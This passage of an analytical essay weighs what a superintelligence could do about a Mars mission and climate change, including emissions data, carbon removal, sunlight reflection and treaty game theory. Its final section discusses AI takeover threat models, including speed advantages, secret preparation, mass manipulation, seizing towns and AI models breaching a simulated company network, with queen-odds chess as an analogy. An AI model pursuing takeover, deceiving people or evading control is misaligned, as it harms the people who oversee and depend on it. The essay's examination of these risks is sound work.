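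SpaceX could also send several ships in the same window. If five different designs each had a 30 percent chance of landing safely, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83 percent. That chance holds only if the designs fail for different reasons. Von Braun's three gliders would all have crashed because he designed them using the same wrong figure for the air. Five ships would also need five times as many refuelling flights as one.

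All the ships in a launch window would leave Earth before the first one reached Mars, so if it crashed, engineers couldn't rebuild the others. But if the ships arrived a few days apart, engineers could still send the later ones new landing software. A human team might need months to find out why the first ship crashed, while a superintelligence might find out quickly enough to save the second.

Robots could do much of the remaining work between launch windows. Once a propellant plant is on Mars, engineers can adjust it by radio at any time, and robots can repair it. If uncrewed ships land in month 6, robots make propellant for 500 days, and one ship takes off again in month 23, a crew could leave in month 26 after a single round of trials.

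An unbounded intelligence would already know which design works, so the crew could leave in the first launch window. But they would have to trust the design without a test flight, and they might reasonably ask for an uncrewed landing first.

### Unable or unwilling

Governments have talked for decades about sending people to Mars, but have spent the money on other things. The 1989 plan would cost more than $1 trillion in today's money, while the world spends about $2.7 trillion a year on its armed forces. One rich country could pay for the mission over a few decades, without the agreement among many states that some climate measures require. Since no country has tried, nobody knows whether the engineering would have worked.

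Most people have other priorities. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 11 percent of Americans said that sending astronauts to Mars should be a top priority for NASA, while 60 percent said this about watching for asteroids that could hit Earth. SpaceX's shareholders may also have other priorities. City AM quotes finance professor Jay Ritter, who worries that the company's profits "may be squandered on sending people to Mars".

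There are good reasons not to send people to Mars. In their 2022 book *The End of Astronauts*, the astrophysicists Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue that robots can explore the planet for much less money and without risking anyone's life. A crew would also bring billions of microbes, which could make it impossible to tell whether any life found there had come from Mars or from the crew. If these arguments are right, the lack of a crewed mission is a sensible choice and not a problem for a superintelligence to solve.

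Steve Squyres, who led the science team for two Mars rovers, wrote that a person could do in under a minute most of what a rover does on a perfect day. When rovers had to wait for instructions from Earth, that was a strong argument for sending people, but it gets weaker as robots learn to decide for themselves where to drill.

Musk wants people on Mars for a different reason, so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Robots can't serve that purpose, but neither can a first crew of four. The colony would have to make its own medicines, machine parts and computer chips, and according to *Musk Embraces the Moon*, a city that could live without supplies from Earth is still science fiction.

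Whether people are willing also depends on the price. Many voters who would refuse to spend $500 billion might accept $5 billion, and a superintelligence could probably reduce the cost greatly. That would make it easier for people who want to live on Mars to go. But a superintelligence could also build much better robots, which would give scientists who want to know whether anything ever lived there less reason to send people.

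## Climate countermeasures

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly all governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to aim for 1.5°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

People can respond to climate change by emitting less greenhouse gas, removing carbon dioxide (CO₂) from the air, or reflecting some sunlight before it warms the ground. Reflecting sunlight offsets some of the warming but leaves the CO₂ in the air.

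### Cutting emissions

Engineers already know how to cut most emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2022 that measures costing up to $100 per tonne could at least halve global emissions by 2030. More than half of that reduction would cost less than $20 per tonne. Electricity from new solar farms became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu et al., 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2025. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their fossil emissions over the past decade while growing.

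The world as a whole has not managed this. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that CO₂ from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the war with Iran reduced oil use. But deforestation and peat fires are releasing more, so total CO₂ emissions will reach 43.3 billion tonnes, which Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) calls a record. At that rate, the world will emit another 150 billion tonnes in less than four years, and after that the chance of staying below 1.5°C is worse than even. The world would reach the same point for 2°C in about 24 years.

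In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid substantially overshooting 1.5°C of warming. On the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), that path would require total annual greenhouse gas emissions, equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2025, to fall by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. If countries kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

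Cutting emissions by 45 percent in ten years means cutting them by about 6 percent a year. Fossil CO₂ emissions fell by 5.7 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and grounded airliners, and then rose again.

A superintelligence could help most in areas such as steel, cement and long flights, where clean methods are still expensive or immature. For much of the rest, people already know what to do, but the work is slow, costs money and needs somebody to agree to it.

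### Removing carbon dioxide

UNEP's best path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air this century and storing it permanently, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Planting trees works, but permanent deforestation releases about 3.8 billion tonnes a year, and the Global Carbon Project finds that new forests offset only half of that. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO₂ out of the air, remove at most about 2.2 million tonnes a year, which is less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions. To remove all 320 billion tonnes by 2100, these methods would need to average 4.3 billion tonnes a year, nearly 2,000 times as much.

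The laws of nature allow this. They set a minimum energy for separating CO₂ from air, which is approximately

energy per mole = *RT* ln(1/*x*)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature and *x* the share of the air that is CO₂, now about 0.00043. This comes to about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, or roughly what an American household uses in four days. Existing machines need more than ten times as much. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, removing 4.3 billion tonnes a year would take more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. At the theoretical minimum, it would take less than 2 percent. A brilliant chemist could therefore make an enormous difference here, though no chemist could get below the minimum.

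Somebody would still have to build the machines and pay for them. Companies have charged from several hundred dollars to more than $1,000 to remove a tonne of CO₂. Even at $100 per tonne, removing all 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion, or about $430 billion a year until 2100. Few customers want to pay for removal, because everyone on Earth benefits whether they paid or not.

### Reflecting sunlight

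In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. The gas formed tiny droplets that scattered sunlight, and the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could release the same gas about 20 kilometres up. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, and it would need a new kind of aircraft, because existing ones cannot carry heavy loads that high.

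A 2020 study estimated that reflecting sunlight would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. UNEP calculates that every 200 billion tonnes of CO₂ raises peak warming by about 0.1°C, so reversing one degree of warming by removing CO₂ would require removing about 2,000 billion tonnes. At $100 per tonne, that would cost $200 trillion, which would pay for about 11,000 years of the same cooling by reflecting sunlight.

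The comparison makes sunlight reflection look better than it is. The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as the extra CO₂ remained, which could be many centuries. The CO₂ would also keep making the oceans more acidic.

### Schmidt's bet

In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was asked whether AI's energy demand was compatible with climate goals. ITPro quotes him as saying the world would miss those goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

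Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument in 2026. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world will use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". He mentioned solar, nuclear, fusion and hydro power, but did not say which would make that future possible. Jacobin compares his argument with early economic models in which spending much on the climate was not worthwhile because richer descendants could afford the damage.

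Both men have money at stake. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has large holdings in AI companies. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Schmidt was right that the world would miss the 1.5°C target, but further emissions still add warming. Waiting five years for a superintelligence while emitting at the current rate would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Schmidt also presented a choice between betting on AI and constraining it, but governments could let companies build AI and require them to run it on clean power.

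Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reply that even if an artificial general intelligence could solve the climate crisis, there is little reason to expect one in time. They doubt that machines will work out how to build something more intelligent than people when people don't know how to do so themselves. This doubt looks weak, because sixteen days after they published the paper, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had not known how to find either.

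Their worry about time is stronger, and it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose one appeared in 2031 with a perfect design for a one-gigawatt fusion power station. If builders finished the first ten stations in 2036 and doubled the number every two years, they would match today's electricity supply in about 2053. By then, on UNEP's best path, warming should already have peaked. The stations also wouldn't directly cut emissions from cars, boilers and cement works that don't run on electricity.

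*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy chapter from Stellenbosch University, makes the related objection that a maximally intelligent machine might need so much time and computing power that its answer would come too late. That would be true of a machine that examined every possibility, but AI models don't, and the chapter recognises that a useful system would have to ignore what is irrelevant. Its better point is that enthusiasts seldom explain how greater creativity or social skill would end global warming. One can explain how creativity might help remove CO₂, since the machines that do it waste so much energy and could be better designed. It is much harder to explain how a superintelligence would close a coal power station that its owners want to keep open.

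### What AI emits and what it might save

Part of the bet is that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated both in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, as did the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues in their 2025 paper *Green and intelligent*. Stern's team considered how AI could help run electricity grids with more wind and solar power, improve meat substitutes and speed up the switch to electric cars.

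| Estimate | Year | Billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from data centres' electricity (IEA) | 2024 | 0.18 |
| The same, forecast (IEA) | 2035 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Added emissions from AI and data centres (Stern) | 2035 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Savings if existing uses of AI become widespread (IEA) | 2035 | 1.4 |
| Savings in electricity, food and cars (Stern) | 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 |

AI's own emissions are still small. Energy use produced nearly 38.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*, so data centres cause about half a percent of these emissions. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that AI will use 3 percent of the world's energy by 2030. But the IEA's forecast of just under 3 percent was for data centres' share of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Hattiangadi and colleagues also expect fossil fuels to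 supply most of AI's extra demand, whereas Khoo (2026), in *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine*, cites an IEA forecast that coal and gas together will supply just over 40 percent.

For the companies concerned, the increase is large. Elsayed-Ali (2025) reports rises of 48 percent in Google's emissions and 29 percent in Microsoft's.

The savings are much less certain than the emissions because the savings depend on what people do. A better meat substitute cuts no emissions if people don't eat it. Software that finds shorter routes makes driving cheaper, so people may drive more. The IEA warned that nothing yet ensured that the uses it considered would spread.

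Some of the companies' claims have almost no support. Google has said that AI could help cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Khoo traces the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based it on experience with clients. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) examined prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that only 26 percent cited published academic research, while 36 percent cited nothing. Most of the claims were about older, specialised systems that use little energy, and Joshi found no example of a consumer chatbot that had led to substantial cuts. General-purpose models can now design proteins and prove theorems, so they may yet find better batteries or catalysts, but the companies claimed benefits before they had evidence.

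Even if Stern and colleagues are right, the savings would not close the gap between countries' pledges and a path below 2°C. Subtracting AI's own emissions leaves savings of between 1.6 and 5 billion tonnes a year in 2035. UNEP's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, puts the gap in that year at 6 billion tonnes, and the gap to the best path for 1.5°C at 16 billion. Countries may also already be counting on some of these savings to meet their pledges.

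### A hundred countries

Schmidt blamed the failure to meet climate goals on poor organisation, which is a different problem from a lack of good ideas. Economists call the underlying difficulty a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted, but each has an incentive to leave the effort to others.

Suppose there are 100 countries, and each can take a measure that costs it 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Each measure brings total benefits of 100 for a cost of 10, so the countries together gain 90. But the country that pays gets back only 1, so it loses 9.

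| Other countries that act | Result for a country that acts | Result for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 41 | 50 |
| 99 | 90 | 99 |

A country is 9 better off if it does nothing, whatever the others do. If all 100 do nothing, each ends up with 0, although each could have had 90 if all had acted.

Every government in this example could study the table, know that the others had studied it too, and still do best by holding back. A superintelligence that explained the problem to them would tell them nothing new. This counts against the premise that plans fail only because the planner didn't know something. Deutsch could fairly reply that the governments don't know how to change the situation so that cooperating is in each one's interest, but that knowledge would help only if they accepted the change.

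Real countries differ, which sometimes helps. A large country that received 15 of the 100 units of benefit would gain 5 by acting alone. Closing a coal power station also gives people nearby cleaner air, a benefit that stays within the country. Other countries earn a lot from selling oil and gas and may lose even if everyone acts. The United States has left the Paris Agreement. The Mail & Guardian reports that the gap between countries' pledges and their policies seemed to narrow in 2026 mainly because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge.

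### Changing the payoffs

The most promising thing a superintelligence could do is make the measure cheaper. If the cost fell from 10 to 0.9, each country would gain 0.1 by acting alone and would need no treaty. If it fell only to 2, a country that acted alone would still lose 1, so a fivefold reduction would not remove the need for a treaty.

Solar power is now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places, which is one reason emissions are growing more slowly. Much of the fall in price came from building panels in larger numbers and learning from the experience, so intelligence was only part of the cause. A superintelligence could also help an oil company find and pump oil more cheaply, and the company would then give up more profit by leaving the oil in the ground.

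A superintelligence might also write better treaties, but countries might still refuse to sign them. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if all 100 countries sign. Each country would gain 90 with the treaty and 0 without it, so each should sign. But if one refuses, the other 99 would still gain 89 each by going ahead without it, and the country that refused would gain 99 without contributing anything. It therefore has good reason to refuse and wait for the others to change the treaty.

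If countries can always renegotiate like this, only a small treaty is stable. With eleven members, each gets 11 at a cost of 10, a gain of 1. If one leaves, the remaining ten only break even and have no reason to continue, so each member does better by staying. With twelve members, one can leave knowing the other eleven will carry on. The treaty therefore shrinks to eleven, leaving 89 countries that do nothing.

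If members of a climate treaty imposed tariffs that cost each outsider more than 9, every country would do better to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals also helped. However, fossil fuels are a much bigger part of every economy than those chemicals were, and members have to be willing to bear the cost of the tariffs themselves. A superintelligence could calculate the right tariff and detect cheating from satellite images, but it could not sign the treaty on a country's behalf.

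Persuasion might also work. If a government valued a benefit abroad a tenth as much as one at home, it would value the measure at 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which is more than the cost of 10, so it would pay. A superintelligence with great social skills might persuade voters to care that much, though it could also deceive them into it. If it had enough power, it could instead force every country to act, but then people would have a ruler they had not chosen.

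The National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* quotes Mohamed Adow, who directs the think tank Power Shift Africa, as saying that "the technology is racing ahead while political leadership is dragging its feet." If he is right, cheaper technology will help, but less than it would if technology were the main obstacle.

### Who sets the temperature

Reflecting sunlight is so cheap that one country could do it alone, even if others objected. Suppose three countries want to cool the world by 0, 0.5 and 1 degree. The third can send up enough aircraft to spray reflective droplets for a full degree of cooling, and the others have no easy way to remove the droplets. The country that wants the most cooling therefore sets the temperature for everyone. The others could threaten its aircraft, or release a powerful greenhouse gas to cancel the cooling.

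Countries would not all want the same temperature even if they agreed on every fact. A hot country whose farm workers are collapsing from the heat has good reason to want a cooler world, while a cold country whose ports freeze every winter may prefer a warmer one. Suppose one degree of cooling benefits the hot country by 5 and harms the cold one by 2, while half a degree benefits the hot country by 3 and harms the cold one by 0.5. A government that wants the greatest total benefit would choose one degree, for a net benefit of 3 rather than 2.5. A government that thinks no country may harm another without its consent would choose no cooling. A superintelligence could supply all these numbers, but they do not determine which rule to follow.

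A superintelligence might find a bargain, as a mediator might for the brother and sister with the house. If the hot country paid the cold one 3 to agree to one degree, the hot country would gain 2 and the cold one would gain 1. But many hot countries are poor, and their people may ask why they should pay to undo warming that richer countries caused.

The side effects would also vary by region. Sunlight drives evaporation, so dimming it enough to cancel all the warming would reduce the world's total rainfall. If aircraft released the droplets only in the northern hemisphere, tropical rain would move south. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere preceded three of the four driest summers in Africa's Sahel region between 1900 and 2010. Spreading the droplets over both hemispheres should reduce that danger, and a superintelligence could probably choose where to release them and how much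 to use much better than people can.

A superintelligence would still have trouble settling who was to blame for a disaster. Suppose a region has a severe drought in 5 percent of years without spraying and 7 percent with it, and a drought ruins the harvest after spraying begins. Because long-range forecasts give only probabilities, nobody can say whether that drought would have happened anyway. One could attribute two out of every seven such droughts to the spraying. The farmers might be owed compensation for the whole harvest, for two sevenths of it, or for none if the spraying had saved them from a worse heatwave, and people would have to agree on which was fair.

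Even small experiments have failed for lack of consent. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation, a state-owned company, cancelled a balloon flight for a Harvard research group after the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected. The flight would have tested equipment and released nothing. In 2023 Mexico announced a ban on such experiments after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission.

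Suddenly stopping a large programme could be worse than never starting it. If the programme were offsetting one degree of warming and a war grounded the aircraft, the droplets would fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two. Most of that warming would return within about ten years, several times faster than the world is warming now. Farmers, forests and coral reefs would have very little time to adapt.

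Some researchers think this danger is exaggerated. The aircraft would be cheap, so several countries could keep spares, and they would have some months to resume flights before much of the warming returned. A superintelligence could organise reliable backups, but would have to protect them from any country that wanted the programme to end.

The countries could also end the spraying safely by reducing it gradually, but the hidden warming would still return, only more slowly. To stop without any warming, they would first have to remove about 2,000 billion tonnes of CO₂. At 4.3 billion tonnes a year, that would take about 465 years.

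## Whether an AI must be all-powerful to be dangerous

If a superintelligence could solve every problem, it could also get past anyone who tried to stop it. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore depend on the same claim as promises that it will give people eternal life and repair the climate. In the most dramatic scenarios, an AI invents a technology that nobody has thought of, foresees how people will respond, and takes control of the world before anyone notices.

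Limits on an AI's abilities don't by themselves make it safe, just as a burglar who can't open a bank vault can still empty most of the houses in a street. Some critics reply that no mind could foresee so much or invent so freely, and conclude that the danger is imaginary. They may be right about the limits, but to show that AI is safe, they would also have to show that an AI with those limits couldn't do great harm.

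People who fear an AI takeover can also leave a step out of their argument. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that much of the debate has tried to show only that AI systems might seize vast power. This leaves open whether people would then lose theirs. A company that owns every house in a town has great power over its tenants, but they may still vote, change jobs and move away.

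### The god scenario

*The tyranny of the god scenario* (Wulfsohn, 2018) describes how the idea of an all-powerful AI can take over a person's thinking. In this scenario, a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly, has complete power over humanity, and either saves or destroys it. Wulfsohn would have put the chance of this well below 50 percent, but thought about little else. Slower progress, or machines that people could control, "felt much less real". Even a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection reminded Wulfsohn how helpless people might one day be.

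This complaint is about how much attention the god scenario gets, and Wulfsohn still calls the scenario a real possibility that people should prepare for. Heninger and Johnson similarly say that the possibility of superintelligence probably takes up too much of people's thinking.

An AI could be dangerous without being able to do everything. When asked which other outcomes were worrying, Wulfsohn described one in which people keep control of AI and several world powers get advanced systems at about the same time. Today's institutions would then survive, along with all their problems. A reader suggested that AI weapons might undermine nuclear deterrence, or that an arms race might end in war, before an all-powerful AI existed. For example, a system that was very good at finding hidden submarines could frighten a nuclear power into a terrible decision, even if it could do little else.

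### Limits on foresight and invention

Chaos in the brain might make it harder to control a particular person precisely for a long time, as Heninger and Johnson suggest, but much manipulation doesn't require such control. A fraudster who phones 10,000 people doesn't need to know which of them will believe the story. If one in a thousand does, ten people will send money.

titotal, who doubted that a mind could learn physics from a falling apple, has also argued that an AI could not invent radically new technology by calculation alone. Physicists know the equations that govern ordinary matter, but the work of solving them exactly grows so fast with the number of electrons that no computer could finish it for most useful materials. Researchers use approximations instead, and these are sometimes too inaccurate to replace a test in the laboratory. The problem gets worse when a plan depends on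 several untested inventions. If each of five inventions had an 80 percent chance of working the first time, all five would work only about one time in three.

An AI might find better approximations, and nobody knows how much better they could get. But the objection is serious for any scenario in which an AI must act quickly and in secret. It matters less if the AI's owners give it laboratories and a budget, because it could then run its experiments openly for years.

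### One or two advantages

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't think an AI would need to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, says that strong superiority on one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage".

One such dimension is speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose an AI needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neuron firing. It could still do this a million times a second, 10,000 times as often as the neuron, and so fit more than a year of human thinking into an hour. It would still have to wait for physical processes, such as cement setting. This is an estimate of what physics allows, not a forecast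 for any particular machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors, who they say needed only modest advantages in technology and planning to dominate other peoples. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. The example supports the idea that a small force can win without being all-powerful, but it is weak evidence that cleverness was the reason. An AI in the same position would need help from people, who might refuse.

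An essay in Persuasion rejects the idea that machines could keep improving themselves without limit, since nearly every real process eventually levels off. That is probably true, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that machines far surpass humans before their improvement levels off.

### Chess without a queen

In chess, the stronger player can give odds by starting without one or more pieces, which tests how far skill can make up for a bad position.

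An older forum post used this to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It put AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, at about 3500 on the Elo rating scale, and a grandmaster at about 2500. It took a pawn to be worth about 200 points, so a missing queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1500. The Elo formula turns a rating advantage of *d* points into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

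With an advantage of 1,000 points, the grandmaster should score about 99.7 percent.

Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play with missing pieces. An ordinary program evaluates moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down, it rates every move as hopeless. The volunteers' versions learned by playing against programs that imitate people, and they choose moves that lead to positions where people make mistakes. They also avoid exchanging pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, explains that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 (Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

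The scores below come from Kaufman's posts there and in Restrepo's discussion thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), and from two reports by the Leela Chess Zero project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes plus two seconds per move.

| Human opponent | Leela's missing piece | Time limit | Leela's result |
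|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players | Queen | Bullet (under 3 minutes) | Drew the match |
| Jaan Ehlvest, once world number five | Queen | 3+0 | Won 3 to 1 |
| Levy Rozman, international master | Queen | 5+3 | Lost 3 to 2 |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen, but Xiong also gave up a knight | 3+1 | Lost 20 to 14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
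| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14 to 2 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, up to international master | Rook | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

Ehlvest was 63 and had a rating of 2532, so by the forum post's reasoning he should have won nearly every game. He thought he had lost mainly because he moved too fast. But other strong players also struggled. In March 2025, according to Restrepo's thread, the queen-odds version had 93 wins and 92 losses, plus some draws, in 3+2 games against players of about international master strength. One much weaker player in the thread had always thought that "being a queen ahead would be enough to win against god", but lost every game, even with 15 minutes on the clock.

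According to Leela Chess Zero, by December 2025 a person needed a rating of about 2400, nearly international master strength, to break even at queen odds in blitz. The forum post's estimate was therefore about 900 points too low for fast games.

In slow games, a grandmaster may still be able to beat a chess engine that starts without its queen. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove very little, because people make silly mistakes when they have only a few minutes (Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*). Kaufman accepted that the engine Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that it was hard to persuade titled players to play them for small prizes and that cheats were harder to catch. With a rook missing, Leela's rating was about 600 points lower at 90+30 (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move) than at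 3+2. If the same drop applied with a queen missing, Leela would play a slow game at about 1800, and a grandmaster would score about 98 percent. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin was already beating Leela consistently at 8+3 in March 2025.

The Jerusalem games show that Leela is still hard to beat at smaller odds when its opponents have more time. Leela played up to 12 games at once at blitz speed, while its opponents could think for an hour and a half. No player with an accuracy score below 97 percent, as measured by another chess program, beat it at rook odds. Many of the players were teenagers whose official ratings probably understated their strength, which makes Leela's result more impressive.

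### What the game leaves out

The LessWrong post *some data from leelapieceodds* compares playing against the chess engine Leela to playing chess while tired, because the player keeps blundering. It recommends the experience to people who assume that a better starting position usually beats greater intelligence. Its graphs cover many combinations of missing pieces, but the post warns that the statistics probably overstate Leela's strength.

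Leela starts so far behind that it can't win, or even draw, unless its human opponent blunders, as one participant in Whittington's thread pointed out. People can learn to blunder less. A reader of the LessWrong post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess eventually beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces until Leela had few moves left, then checked that each of them was harmless. This suggests that people could also make AI safer by limiting what a system can do so that they can check all of it.

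In other ways, chess gives the machine advantages it would not have in the real world. Even a weak player with an extra queen could win easily with another program's help, but the rules forbid it. Outside chess, people could use other AIs to defend themselves against one AI. They could also switch the machine off, which chess players may not do. Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025, while an AI trying to take over a country would have no earlier takeovers to practise on.

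But chess also leaves out advantages that an AI might have. Leela can't invent a new piece, bribe anyone or make copies of itself. It also can't choose how long its opponent has to think, and the results depend heavily on that. Over 60 moves, a 90+30 game gives a player 24 times as long as a 3+2 blitz game. In a real conflict with a much faster AI, people might have to make decisions as quickly as blitz players do.

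Computer networks are closer to the real world than chess is. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models a head start, and that real attackers would also have to get past safeguards and defenders.

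### Whether harm is easier than help

If causing harm requires solving fewer problems than helping does, an AI could become dangerous long before it could deliver what optimists promise. The essay in Persuasion suggests that the opposite is more likely. It argues that the warnings become much more plausible if readers replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI might help people deflect an asteroid or prevent a famine. Someone might use it to design a dangerous virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine.

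These benefits are plausible, but many need a lot of things to go right. Suppose a Mars ship has 100 essential parts, each with a 99 percent chance of working. The chance that they all work is about 37 percent, while a saboteur needs to ruin only one to make the ship fail. Engineers protect ships by adding spares, but then they have to design, pay for and test those too.

Harm is also not subject to some of the limiting factors that slow down help. A company may need years of trials to show that a new drug is safe, but a swindler can sell a fake one tomorrow. A climate treaty needs the agreement of many governments. An AI willing to hurt people could often act without that kind of cooperation, as an arsonist does.

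The advantage shrinks as the intended harm gets bigger. Suppose an AI tried to take control of 1,000 towns and had an independent 99 percent chance of succeeding in each. Its chance of taking all of them would be about one in 23,000. As with scattered backup copies of a person, that protection would fail if the towns all depended on one electricity grid or one piece of software.

An AI that wanted to do without people would have even more to solve. It would have to keep power stations running, replace broken chips and mine the materials for new ones. A Mars colony would face many of the same practical problems. The AI might also have to prepare in secret. SpaceX could learn from its lost Starships and try again, but an AI whose first attempt failed in public might not get another. An AI that made mistakes about any of this could still cause a disaster, because even a failed plan can kill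 people.

Causing a disaster probably requires solving fewer problems than preventing every disaster, but taking permanent control of the whole world might require solving as many as fulfilling the grandest promises made for superintelligence. How much defenders can do with their own AI depends partly on how fast they can put its answers to use. If a burglar's AI finds a flaw in a popular lock, the burglar can use it that evening. The manufacturer's AI may design a better lock the same evening, but replacing a million locks could take months. The manufacturer would do better to have its AI look for flaws before it sells the locks.
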